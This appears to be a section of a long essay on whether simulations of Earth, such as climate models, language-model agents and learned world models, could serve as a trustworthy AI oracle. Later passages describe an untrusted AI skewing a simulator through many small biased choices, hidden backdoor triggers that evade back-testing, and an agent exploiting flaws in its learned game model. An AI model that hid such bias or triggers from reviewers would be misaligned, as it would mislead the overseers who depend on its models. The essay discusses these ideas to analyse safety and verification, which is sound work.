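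Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI could invent the missing details while the simulation runs and fix any inconsistencies. If the simulated people noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit their memories or restart from an earlier point. But if an oracle worked this way, people would have to trust the AI as much as if it had reported the answer directly, because it would choose the details on which the answer depended and fix the inconsistencies that might have shown them that something was wrong.

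Bostrom's 2003 paper made an exception for devices that people build to exploit microscopic events and whose results they can check independently. Inventing plausible results for these devices may not be enough even to fool the simulation's inhabitants. Much of modern medicine and electronics depends on such devices.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that, because of limits on computing and prediction, a simulation could imitate the laws of the universe but not even parts of the actual universe. A simulation that imitates only the laws might be enough for finding a vaccine, but it cannot predict how a particular government's policy will turn out.

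### Vazza's calculation

The most detailed published estimate of what simulating Earth would require also comes from the debate about whether we live in a simulation. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) considers three cases: the entire visible universe, Earth in full detail, and Earth in the least detail he thinks would be compatible with experiments.

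He does not count atoms. Instead he uses the Bekenstein bound, a result from the physics of black holes that limits how much information can fit into a region of space:

*I* = 2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2)

Here *E* is the total energy in the region, including its mass-energy, *R* is its radius, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. Vazza then counts Landauer's minimum energy for each bit at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of deep space.

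Simulating the visible universe would take about 10^30 times the energy the universe contains. For Earth in full detail, down to the Planck scale of about 10^-33 centimetres, the bound gives 9.8 × 10^74 bits, and setting up the simulation alone would take 2.55 × 10^52 joules. (The paper's summary table gives a slightly higher figure, 3.0 × 10^52.) Vazza compares this with turning all the matter in a globular cluster, a dense ball of stars, into energy. The Sun would need about 2 × 10^18 years to supply that much, and each further step of the simulation would take about the same amount again. He also cites Sandberg's 1999 estimate that a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could hold about 10^47 bits, so the simulation would fill some 10^28 of them.

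This case has little bearing on an oracle. The Bekenstein bound gives the most information that anything of Earth's size and energy could hold, about 10^23 times as much as the list of atoms. Vazza recognises that describing a system's behaviour may take fewer bits than the bound allows, but finds it implausible that his figures could fall by several orders of magnitude. That may be right for a simulation that is error-free at every scale, but a question about malaria gives no reason to follow events at the Planck scale.

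His reduced-detail Earth is closer to what an oracle would need. He based the resolution on the finest physical event observed passing through the whole planet. Detectors have picked up neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, at energies of around 10^17 electronvolts, and a neutrino of that energy has a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10^-21 centimetres. He reasons that any coarser simulation would conflict with those observations. Scaling down the information in proportion to area gives 1.65 × 10^51 bits, which would take 4.3 × 10^28 joules to set up, or about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

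The obstacle in this case is time. To follow such a neutrino, the simulation must advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so each simulated second requires more than 10^31 steps. Vazza assumes the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a black hole about a nanometre in radius. Even then, one simulated second would take between 4 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 real seconds, or about one million to 95 million years, depending on the black hole's temperature.

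If neutrinos could be handled more crudely, Vazza would use steps of 10^-20 seconds, which he gives as the shortest interval ever measured directly. The simulation would still run slower than real time. But femtosecond steps are enough for chemistry. If his black hole needed one operation per bit per step, his figures imply that it would then run about eight to 560 times faster than real time, though he doesn't make this comparison himself. So his conclusion about time depends on the neutrinos, which have no plausible effect on malaria deaths. The energy needed would still be far out of reach unless the machine erased almost none of its bits. Vazza mentions reversible computing only in a note, where he correctly says that error correction makes some erasing unavoidable, but that doesn't settle how much.

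Supporters of the simulation hypothesis mainly reply that Vazza tested the wrong thing. Bostrom says that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point". Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary in *Frontiers in Physics*, which had also published Vazza's paper. In the Simulism article, they accept that his calculations are probably correct, but say that Bostrom's hypothesis requires a computer to simulate people's experience, not the physics of a planet. Vazza had argued that people who share a consistent world and do experiments in it would soon force the computer to model the planet in great detail. Edge and Brown call this an assertion without an argument. Vazza (2026) replied in a post that he stood by his paper and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

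In *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, which has not been peer-reviewed, Perrella, D'Amore and Maffettone (2026) propose calculating events only when something interacts with them. They take the idea from the immune system, which can produce perhaps 10^15 receptors but might use only a million of its cell lines against a given infection, or one in a billion. They admit they cannot estimate the saving for a simulated universe. But their definition of an observer includes any physical system that interacts with another. Atoms in the ground and the air interact constantly, so it is hard to see which of them the computer could skip.

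Bostrom, Edge and Brown seem to me to have the stronger case in the argument over whether we live in a simulation, because a convincing experience does not require a complete planet. That doesn't help an oracle, because its users want to know about the real planet. Its simulation could omit the neutrinos Vazza discusses, but it would have to model parasites accurately.

### Measuring the starting state

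An infinitely fast computer with unlimited memory would still need to be told where everything is.

Quantum mechanics limits what anyone can find out, because the more precisely an instrument fixes a particle's position, the less definite its speed becomes. If an instrument locates an oxygen atom to within a hundredth of a nanometre, the uncertainty in the atom's speed is at least 200 metres per second, about half the typical speed of its random motion in any one direction at room temperature. After only 50 femtoseconds, this would add as much uncertainty to the atom's position as there was at the start. A better instrument could not avoid this limit. Copying the atom's quantum state and measuring the copies would not work either, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state perfectly.

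Looking that closely would also destroy the planet. Light can pick out details only about as small as its wavelength, so seeing details a hundredth of a nanometre across would take X-rays. Each photon of that wavelength carries tens of thousands of times the energy of a chemical bond. One photon for each of Earth's atoms would add up to about 2 × 10^36 joules. If the planet absorbed 1% of that, it would take in about 80 times the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity.

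Much of the planet is out of reach. The deepest borehole goes down about 12 kilometres, out of more than 6,000 to the centre of Earth. Geologists study the interior by timing earthquake waves, and Vazza puts the best resolution they achieve at around 100 kilometres. A cube of rock that wide contains roughly 10^44 atoms. Not knowing the details of the interior would hardly matter for many questions about the next ten years, unless a volcano erupted. Not knowing what is inside people's heads would matter more, and no existing instrument can map all the connections in a living brain.

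Finally, the measurements have to reach the computer. A channel carrying 10^15 bits per second would need about 3 × 10^29 years to deliver 10^52 bits. A trillion trillion such channels together would still need about 300,000 years. The instruments could time-stamp their readings, so the snapshot would not have to arrive all at once, but the simulation would start about 300,000 years behind the real world.

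People would therefore have to use a set of starting states that all fit the measurements, as the malaria agency did. An exact simulator could calculate what follows from each one, but nobody would know which, if any, matched the real Earth. Small errors also tend to grow, so even a nearly perfect match might not stay close for long.

### Referring to a simulation without running it

If an AI's goal only refers to the simulation, nobody would have to run it, and the measurements might be unnecessary too. The mathematical definition could start from a simple early state of the universe, apply the laws of physics, and identify the right planet by a distinctive object on it, much as the earlier plan located its vessel by a marker. But if the laws involve chance, many possible histories will contain that object and lead to different messages, so the definition would need a rule for choosing among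 them or combining them.

The laws would still have to be exact. Physicists have no tested theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Engineers can usually ignore this gap because they can check their models against experiments and correct them. Nobody could correct the definition this way, because nobody would ever see its result. If the laws were slightly wrong, the definition might describe a world where life never began, so nobody there would have written the message the AI was pursuing.

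Some results are easy to reason about without calculating them. The number 7^(10^100) has too many digits to write down, but we can prove in a few lines that its last digit is 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four. We know of no similar shortcut for predicting what a civilization would write after thousands of years of research, and there may not be one. The AI's estimate would presumably come from a much rougher model of people and their institutions.

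## What an approximate simulation of Earth can predict

Every simulation of Earth run so far is approximate. A typical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide and stores one temperature, one humidity and one wind for each. This avoids the impossible amount of computation needed to track atoms, but it also limits what the model can predict.

Replacing detail with averages can change the result as well as blur it. Suppose half of a box holds air damp enough to form cloud, and the other half is so dry that the average humidity is too low for cloud. A model that keeps only the average simulates a clear sky and lets too much sunlight reach the ground. Modellers correct for this with a parameterisation, a formula that estimates how much cloud a box with a given average humidity usually contains. A good formula gives the right amount of cloud over a season but cannot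 show which town was under cloud on a particular day.

### How quickly small errors grow

Even a model with perfect formulas would have to start from one of many states that fit the measurements. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) pointed out that nobody could then say which later state will follow. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, two nearly identical starting states drift apart until they are no more alike than two days picked at random from the same season. The time this takes is called the predictability horizon, and beyond it a forecast does no better than the long-run average.

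Suppose errors double every 1.5 days, and new instruments make the starting state a thousand times more accurate. The error needs about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024) to grow back to its old size:

10 × 1.5 days = 15 days

So making the starting error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by about 15 days. Over ten years the error would double about 2,400 times, so a forecast that long would require a starting error smaller by a factor of roughly 10^733. No instrument could achieve that, and quantum mechanics would limit the precision long before that point.

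The 1.5-day doubling time is a round number. Buizza (2010), in *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, traces how estimates fell from five days in 1966 to three in 1969, and to 1.85 in Lorenz (1982). By the winter of 2000–01 the figure was 1.14 days at the start of a forecast and 1.42 a day later. The estimates fell because the models became more realistic, partly by including smaller features, in which errors grow quickly.

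### Lorenz's ceiling

The calculation above assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate, but Lorenz argued in 1969 that they do not. An error in the position of a single cloud grows much faster than an error in the position of a storm system a thousand kilometres wide, and errors in small features spread to larger ones. Measuring smaller and smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less and less time.

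Lecture slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, show how this produces a ceiling. They estimate the time an error takes to spread from features of one size to features twice as large as

*t*(*k*) = *k*^(−3/2) *E*(*k*)^(−1/2)

where *k* is the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller features, and *E*(*k*) is the energy of the winds at that scale. In ordinary turbulence *E* is proportional to *k*^(−5/3), so *t* is proportional to *k*^(−2/3). Each halving of size then multiplies the time by about 0.63. If the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days (an invented figure), an error that starts in the tiniest eddies reaches them after

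5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … ≈ 13.5 days

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total of 13.5 days. For someone who had measured everything down to a thousandth of the largest size, perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only about three hours.

The ceiling depends on how the energy is distributed. If it fell off as *k*^(−3) or faster, the steps would not get shorter and their total would have no limit. Lorenz's model gave horizons of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Its equations describe two-dimensional flow, yet he emphasised results for the *k*^(−5/3) distribution. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* calls this mismatch the main objection to the model.

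Better models have still given similar limits. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre model in groups of ten forecasts whose starting states differed by only a tenth of the present measurement error. By day 15, the forecasts for a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016 had scattered almost as widely as random winters. One forecast made Europe slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States extremely cold, when the United States was actually normal or slightly warm. The researchers put the practical limit for day-to-day weather at about ten days, up from seven days three decades earlier, and estimated that a tenfold better starting state would add at most five days. The simple doubling calculation also gives five days, because a tenfold reduction in error is about 3.3 doublings of 1.5 days each.

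A finer grid does not remove the limit. Buizza compared versions of one model with grid spacings from 210 down to 25 kilometres. The finer grids clearly improved forecasts for about three days. By day seven the benefit was weaker, and at long range he could not detect it.

### What machine-learned weather models add

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are neural networks that forecast the weather without solving the equations of motion. Their developers trained them on decades of data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, to predict a map of the atmosphere from a map of it some hours earlier.

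Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for starting states that would let GraphCast follow the real weather well past two weeks. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, and worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of those times, they tuned the starting state against 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard.

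Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the tuning used the same weather the forecasts were meant to predict. They claim that suitable starting states exist, and they take this as evidence that large weather patterns are predictable for at least 30 days.

The adjustments might instead have compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. When they gave the tuned starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21% on average, at day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. Part of this difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two tuned maps that GraphCast takes as input. But Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted GraphCast's internal weights for each forecast instead of the starting state, and got a similar improvement.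 We therefore can't tell from the success of the tuned forecasts how much of the original error came from the starting state. In a further experiment, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models, which narrowed the gap between the models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. Some of the corrections may therefore describe the real atmosphere.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Tiny errors grow explosively from the smallest scales in physics-based models, as Lorenz described, but not in the usual machine-learned models. Hassanzadeh's team attributes the difference to training data that leave out small and fast events. The version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. When the team ran the one-hour version continuously, tiny errors grew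 much faster and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may come from the network's own mistakes accumulating over 24 times as many steps, since it also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

A simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones allowed a cleaner test, because complete data was available for it. Networks trained on all of this data reproduced the explosive growth of errors. They also forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

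The 30-day result makes a hard two-week limit on forecasts less certain, but does not overturn it. GraphCast's starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it was tuned to match, which counts against the idea that the tuning simply stored the answer. But successive weather maps resemble each other, so those 32 days contain much less independent information than that many numbers could hold. The experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more useful to anyone designing an approximate Earth, because they show that leaving out detail can sometimes improve a forecast. A network can learn the average effect of small events on large ones without also learning the small events' rapid error growth.

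### Why averages last longer than forecasts

A system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable on average. For example, suppose we start with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly double it and drop any whole-number part. An error of one in a million in the starting number spreads over the whole range after about 20 steps, so someone who knows the starting number only that precisely can't predict the result at step 50. Yet for almost any starting number, half the results are above 0.5 in the long run. A different rule might give a different proportion, which one could work out without knowing the starting number.

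Climate is similar. July in Berlin will almost certainly be warmer than January because the city gets more sunlight then, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a particular day next July. Adding greenhouse gases to a model changes the rule and shifts the averages. Some slow phenomena fall between weather and climate, such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. ECMWF attributes much of the success of longer-range forecasts to large, slow patterns like this one, and to slowly changing sea temperatures, soil moisture and sea ice.

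A climate average therefore needs accurate rules but not an accurate starting state. If a formula makes too little cloud in warm air, every run will be wrong in the same direction, just as the health agency's thousand pairs of worlds all shared the mistake about bed nets. For malaria, errors near the ground matter most because that is where the mosquitoes are. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, finds that forecasts have improved greatly since 1982 but still have considerable errors near the surface.

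Long runs can also fail in ways that short forecasts do not reveal. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine machine-learned weather models for a simulated year each. In the runs that failed, values grew without limit, the climate drifted, or the seasons disappeared. The unstable models amplified small, rapid variations, while the stable ones smoothed them out.

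Even a stable network may predict poorly in a new situation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that machine-learned weather models are known to fail at forecasting unprecedented extremes. This matters for an oracle because an intervention often creates conditions that are absent from the training data.

### The best models of the planet

The most detailed model of the whole Earth system described so far has a grid spacing of 1.25 kilometres. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, 2025) ran it on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, using 20,480 "superchips" that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. The model simulated 145.7 days per day of computing on JUPITER, and 91.8 on 8,192 superchips of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer.

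The model tracks energy, water and carbon as they move through the air, land, vegetation, ocean and sea ice, along with the chemistry of life in the sea. Its state is nearly a trillion numbers, which take about eight terabytes to store. The list of Earth's atoms would need roughly 10^38 times as many bits. The model advances the atmosphere in steps of ten seconds.

These speeds come from tests of only three simulated hours that saved no output, and they exclude the time needed to start the model. Such short tests show that the computers can run the model, but not whether its climate stays realistic over a decade. Klocke and colleagues planned a production run of 13 months.

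At the measured speed, ten simulated years would take about 25 days. The health agency wanted two thousand such runs, which would occupy the same 20,480 superchips for about 137 years. A coarser version with a 10-kilometre grid, which leaves out the chemistry of life in the sea, simulates about 800 days per real day on just 40 of the machine's 5,884 nodes. JUPITER could in principle run 147 copies of it at once and finish all two thousand runs in about two months. Many coarse runs are usually more useful than one very detailed run for estimating the effect of a policy.

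Halving the grid spacing takes about eight times as much computing, because it requires four times as many columns and twice as many time steps. By that rule, a global grid fine enough to show a 10-metre pond where mosquitoes breed would need about two million times as much computing as the 1.25-kilometre model.

The model's largest omission is people. It has forests and plankton but no farmers, ministries, roads or prices. Climate researchers usually handle human activity by assuming in advance what people will do. For example, *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) uses simulations that cover 30 years at a resolution of about 9 to 10 kilometres, with greenhouse gas concentrations taken from a fixed scenario called SSP3-7.0. Such a run can show how rainfall might change if concentrations rise as the scenario assumes, but not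 whether people will let them rise.

The European Union's Destination Earth programme is developing "digital twins" of the planet, which are models that use observations of the real Earth and let users test different scenarios. Despite the name, a twin of the climate does not copy everything on Earth, and somebody still has to supply the human decisions.

### Simulating people with language models

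One way to fill the gap is to use language models. A programmer can create an "agent" by giving a model a description of a person and asking it to respond as that person would, then let thousands of these agents interact.

In the best-known attempt to base such agents on real individuals, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built one agent from each interview. They then compared each agent's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with those of the person it represented. The agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026).

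This measure accounts for people's inconsistency. If someone repeated 80% of their answers two weeks later, a score of 85% would mean the agent matched 0.85 × 80% = 68% of the original answers. That is a good result for predicting individuals, but it does not mean the agent was right 85% of the time.

Later work has moved towards policy. *Conditional Endorsement* uses agents based on survey data to simulate how Canadians with different skills would judge their country's AI strategy. It also lists earlier simulations of an economy, campaigns against vaccine hesitancy, and a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares agents given only demographic facts about a person with agents also given some of that person's survey answers, and checks both against real people's attitudes to retirement.

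Checks like these test whether a model can fill in missing answers from people in today's society. The health agency needs to know what people would do after a change that has not happened, when they could also see what their neighbours were doing. Three problems make this harder than filling in missing answers.

Errors that agents share do not cancel out, however many agents there are. Suppose a candidate will win an election by 51% to 49%. If the language model makes every agent two percentage points more likely to vote for the loser, the simulation will predict the wrong winner with high confidence.

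When people respond to one another, a small difference in one person can also change what the whole group does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, one will join if one other person is rioting, one if two others are, and so on up to 99. Everybody ends up rioting. But if the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone. A survey could therefore describe 99 of the 100 people perfectly and still lead to the wrong prediction about the riot. Close elections, bank runs and revolutions are probably all somewhat like this, and nobody knows how fast such errors grow in a society, whereas meteorologists do know this for weather.

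Agents may also behave differently from people over long periods. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), an early study that used language-model agents to simulate how a public crisis unfolds, acknowledges several such weaknesses. The agents' memory worked less well in long runs, their behaviour could become more and more alike, and their training could make them unusually rational. In simulations of real events, they might also repeat what they had learned about those events in training. A successful "prediction" of a past crisis is therefore weak evidence unless the crisis happened after the model's training data ended.

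The agents could still help a ministry find objections it had overlooked, which it could then ask real people about. Finding objections is much easier than predicting how many villagers will still be using bed nets in year seven.

### Predicting without stepping through time

An AI can also forecast without producing a simulated history. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an existing machine-learned weather model to generate more than 10,000 years of synthetic climate, then trained a second network on that data to make a distant forecast in one step instead of hundreds. In controlled tests, the second network nearly matched the model that had generated the data. After it was adjusted to real conditions, its skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's system for forecasts weeks to months ahead.

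Accurate prediction therefore doesn't always require simulating every intermediate day, but the one-step network can't show how a drought develops.

The choice between simulating and predicting directly also exists for questions about people. A language model can estimate the probability that a ministry will approve a programme by June without simulating the ministry, and AI forecasting tournaments score such predictions once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Organisers could score a simulated Earth in the same way, using the share of runs in which the event occurs as its forecast. If the direct forecaster did as well with far less computation, the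 remaining reason to simulate would be that people can inspect what happens inside the simulation.

But tournaments can only settle questions about what actually happens. If the ministry rejects the mosquito release, nobody will learn how many lives it would have saved. A good record on ordinary forecasts is only indirect evidence about that question.

### What the health agency could reasonably ask

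The agency's single question about malaria deaths contains several smaller ones, and an approximate Earth would handle them very differently.

An approximate simulation of Earth could probably give a useful range for rainfall and temperature across a region over the next ten years. These are averages over a large area and a long time, and they depend on physical processes that researchers have studied for decades. The range would be less reliable for a single valley. A drought in a particular district in year six is much too far ahead to predict, though the simulation could estimate how often such droughts occur.

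With a model of mosquitoes and infection added, the agency could estimate how many cases the release would prevent if people kept using their bed nets, and how many if half of them stopped. An approximate Earth would help most with comparisons like this, in which the agency assumes how people will behave, changes that assumption from run to run, and sees how much the answer depends on it. If the release saves lives in every run, the agency does not need to know which assumption is correct.

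It could not rely on the model to predict whether the minister would still be in office in five years, or whether a rumour would turn villages against the programme. It also should not expect simulated scientists to discover a vaccine, as they might on an exact Earth. An approximate world contains only the biology that somebody wrote into it or that a network learned from data, so a drug that works by an unknown mechanism would have no effect there.

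## World models built by AI, and how they could be checked

Nobody has written a program that simulates farmers and ministries along with the weather, and people may need a capable AI's help to do it. But if they don't trust an AI to answer their questions, it is hard to see why they should trust it to build the simulator they would use instead. An AI trying to get the health agency to cancel its mosquito release could build a simulator in which the release goes badly. The agency would then count the simulated deaths itself and be misled, without the AI having to lie about malaria.

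The main objection to a simulation-based oracle is that it moves the problem of trust from the AI's answers to its model, which helps only if a model is easier to check than an answer. A model is easier to check in one respect, because it also makes thousands of predictions about things people already know. But it is also far larger than an answer, so there are many more places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

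### Who writes the model

How well people can check a model depends partly on whether it is code they can read. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, epidemics and particle physics. Writing a model by hand gives people the best understanding of what it assumes and where it stops applying. Suppose one line of a malaria model assumes that 80% of villagers will keep using bed nets after the release. A reviewer can find the line, ask where the number came from, change it to 50% and run the model again. But people may not be able to write an accurate enough model of the world economy or an ecosystem entirely by hand.

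Language models could write much of the code instead. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this code to be fairly readable, because language models learned from programs that people wrote, and they see accuracy as the main difficulty. But if the AI writing the code is untrusted, a reviewer could also approve every line and still miss a bias. Suppose the AI makes twelve choices, each within the range supported by published studies, and each cuts the predicted benefit of the release by 10%. The final prediction would be 0.9^12, or about 28%, of the true benefit, so 40,000 lives saved would become about 11,000.

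A neural network that learns about the world from data does not express what it has learned in readable code, so researchers must try to interpret its internals. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. In theory, the solution is to weigh every explanation that fits the data, as AIXI does, so that disagreement among them appears as uncertainty in the forecast. Nobody can do this exactly for a large problem, though approximate methods are improving.

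Whether people can read a world model is a separate question from whether it was built to mislead them. Nobody can read the weather model GraphCast line by line, but its training rewarded only accurate forecasts, so there is no apparent reason for it to overpredict rain. A readable model written by a hostile author could be more dangerous than an unreadable one produced by ordinary training.

### What back-testing proves

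The natural way to check any of these models is back-testing. People give the model data on the world as it was in, say, 2015, let it predict what happened next, and compare its predictions with the record.

Suppose a model makes 300 such predictions and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

So people can say with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, but only if the 300 test questions are like a random sample of the ones people will ask later.

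Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a failure. That record would stop being a good guide to the car's safety if other drivers began to drive more aggressively around driverless cars. Even without such a change, a car that fails once per million miles on average would complete the test without a failure 37% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that would take about three million miles without a failure.

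The tests must also be independent. Rainfall predictions for 300 districts in one year are not 300 independent tests if the same El Niño affected every district. For questions about the next ten years, the period from 1950 to 2020 contains only seven separate decades, and success on all seven would show only that the error rate is probably below about 35%. The AI may also have read the history of those decades, and avoiding this by testing its model only on later events would mean waiting ten years for the result.

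The worst case is a model that is wrong only about the decision that matters. If nobody has ever released these mosquitoes, no historical test includes a release, so a model could predict every past epidemic correctly and still be completely wrong about what a release would do.

An honest builder could make such a mistake by accident, but a hostile one could add it deliberately and make it appear only when a particular trigger occurs. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models* imagines a simulated agent that misbehaves only when a hash of the date (a scrambled code computed from the date) ends in "23a5b1". A given six-digit hexadecimal ending occurs about once in 17 million days, or 46,000 years. Another possible trigger is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a follow-up to Jermyn's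 post, points out that possible triggers are too numerous to test one by one. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a model's maker can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

The health agency could narrow the gap by releasing mosquitoes in a few districts and comparing the results with predictions made beforehand. It would learn far more from this than from another hundred tests on old epidemics. No such trial is possible for a decision that people can make only once, such as whether to switch on a superhuman AI.

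### What searching over plans does to a model's errors

Back-testing measures how often a model is wrong on typical questions. But if people use the model to search for the best plan, they will tend to pick a plan that the model is unusually wrong about.

Suppose a million plans are equally good, and the simulator scores each with an independent error drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The largest of the million errors will be, on average, about 4.9 standard deviations above zero. If the standard deviation is 10,000 lives, the highest-scoring plan will appear to save about 49,000 more lives than it would, even though the simulator is unbiased. The average overestimate would be about 3.2 standard deviations with a thousand plans and about 6.1 with a billion.

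Searching can still find a good plan, even if its score is inflated. If the plans' true benefits vary as much as the errors do, the top-scoring plan out of a million is overrated by about 3.4 standard deviations, but it is also truly better than the average plan by the same amount.

Rare, large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 100,000 triggers a flaw in the simulator, such as the omission of a pesticide's toxicity, and the flaw raises that plan's score by 20 standard deviations. An agency comparing ten of its own plans has about one chance in 10,000 of triggering it. A search over a million plans will trigger it about ten times, and one of those plans will almost certainly score highest.

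David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated the problem in 2018 with part of the video game *Doom*, in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a network to imitate the game, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from producing fireballs. In the least random version, it survived for about 2,100 time steps, close to the maximum, but in the real game it lasted only about 190, slightly worse than moving at random. Making the imitation more random made its flaws harder to exploit, and the best agent trained that way lasted about 1,100 steps in the real game.

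Vonich and Hakim's tuned weather forecasts may be a milder example. The starting states they found by searching improved GraphCast's forecasts much more than Pangu-Weather's, perhaps partly because those states compensated for GraphCast's errors.

One remedy is to score the winning plan again with a different model. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its score for that plan will be right on average, but two models that learned from the same data will probably share some mistakes. Searching through fewer plans also helps. A model that is good enough to compare ten plans that people wrote may be unsafe for choosing among a million machine-generated ones.

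### Predicting a document from another world

*Conditioning Generative Models* proposes a way to get answers from a model without searching for the best answer. A basic language model predicts how a text will continue, so instead of asking it a question, people could describe a world in which somebody has already found the answer and let the model predict what that person wrote. The post assumes the model remains a good predictor of the world whatever description people give it. Jermyn wrote it in response to a prompt from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

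In its most ambitious example, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in 2000, controls every chip with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2% of its income on AI safety, all for 2,000 years. In 4000, researchers publish a textbook, with proofs, on how to build a safe superhuman AI, and others spend a century checking it. The description ends with "The contents of the textbook are:" and the model predicts the rest. This has much the same aim as the plan to copy a civilization onto an ancient Earth, but nobody has to compute the civilization's history.

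*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argues that asking a model to predict should be safer than asking it to optimise, because a predictor tends to produce likely worlds rather than extreme ones. Given a description of a world with many paperclips, the model will predict that someone bought them from a shop, not that a machine turned everything into paperclips.

The argument is weaker when the described history is very unlikely, as two thousand years of worldwide restraint surely is. Suppose the described history has a true probability of one in a billion, but the model wrongly assigns a probability of one in a million to another way of producing the same evidence. Then about 999 of every 1,000 textbooks it predicts will come from the mistaken explanation, which might even involve a hostile AI writing the textbook. Jermyn recognises that the proposal depends heavily on the model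 staying reliable when given unusual descriptions.

People also can't specify that a problem has been solved, because the model takes only observations as input. They can specify a newspaper reporting a solution, but one commenter pointed out that the same newspaper could appear in a world where everyone is mistaken.

Jermyn suggests generating several textbooks from different descriptions, comparing them, and testing their proofs with software that people have built themselves. If a description includes a brilliant researcher who has solved 47 open problems, people can start by asking her for some of the proofs. Checking a proof is a strong test because it works no matter who wrote the proof. But a proof that a design is "safe" shows only that the design meets the proof's definition of safety, which may be inadequate, and agreement among textbooks is weak evidence if one faulty model produced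 them all.

Another commenter doubted that the model would simulate anything. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a text predictor might produce the textbook in a similar way. If the two thousand years of history only prime the model, the commenter could not see how the method was any safer than asking for a textbook with proofs. Jermyn admittedly used "simulation" loosely, to mean only that the model predicts observations as if they came from a simulation. A reply in the thread said people couldn't just ask because a text predictor has no particular tendency to answer truthfully. It predicts what would probably come next, which after a hard question might be a confident wrong answer.

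That reply gives a good reason to choose the description carefully, since a text by a competent author is more likely to be correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint about safety. The model produces only the text, so nobody can visit the year 3000 and see how the research is going. People still have to judge the textbook as a direct report.

Hubinger, Jermyn and three colleagues developed the approach at length in 2023. It remains a proposal, and the leading AI systems have become less suitable for it. Their developers now train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, so the systems no longer just predict text.

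### Proving that a plan is safe

A different proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, is meant for cases where people may not trust the AI that writes the plans, so they check each plan against a separate model. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name for a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes what the AI's outputs would do. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the plan meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

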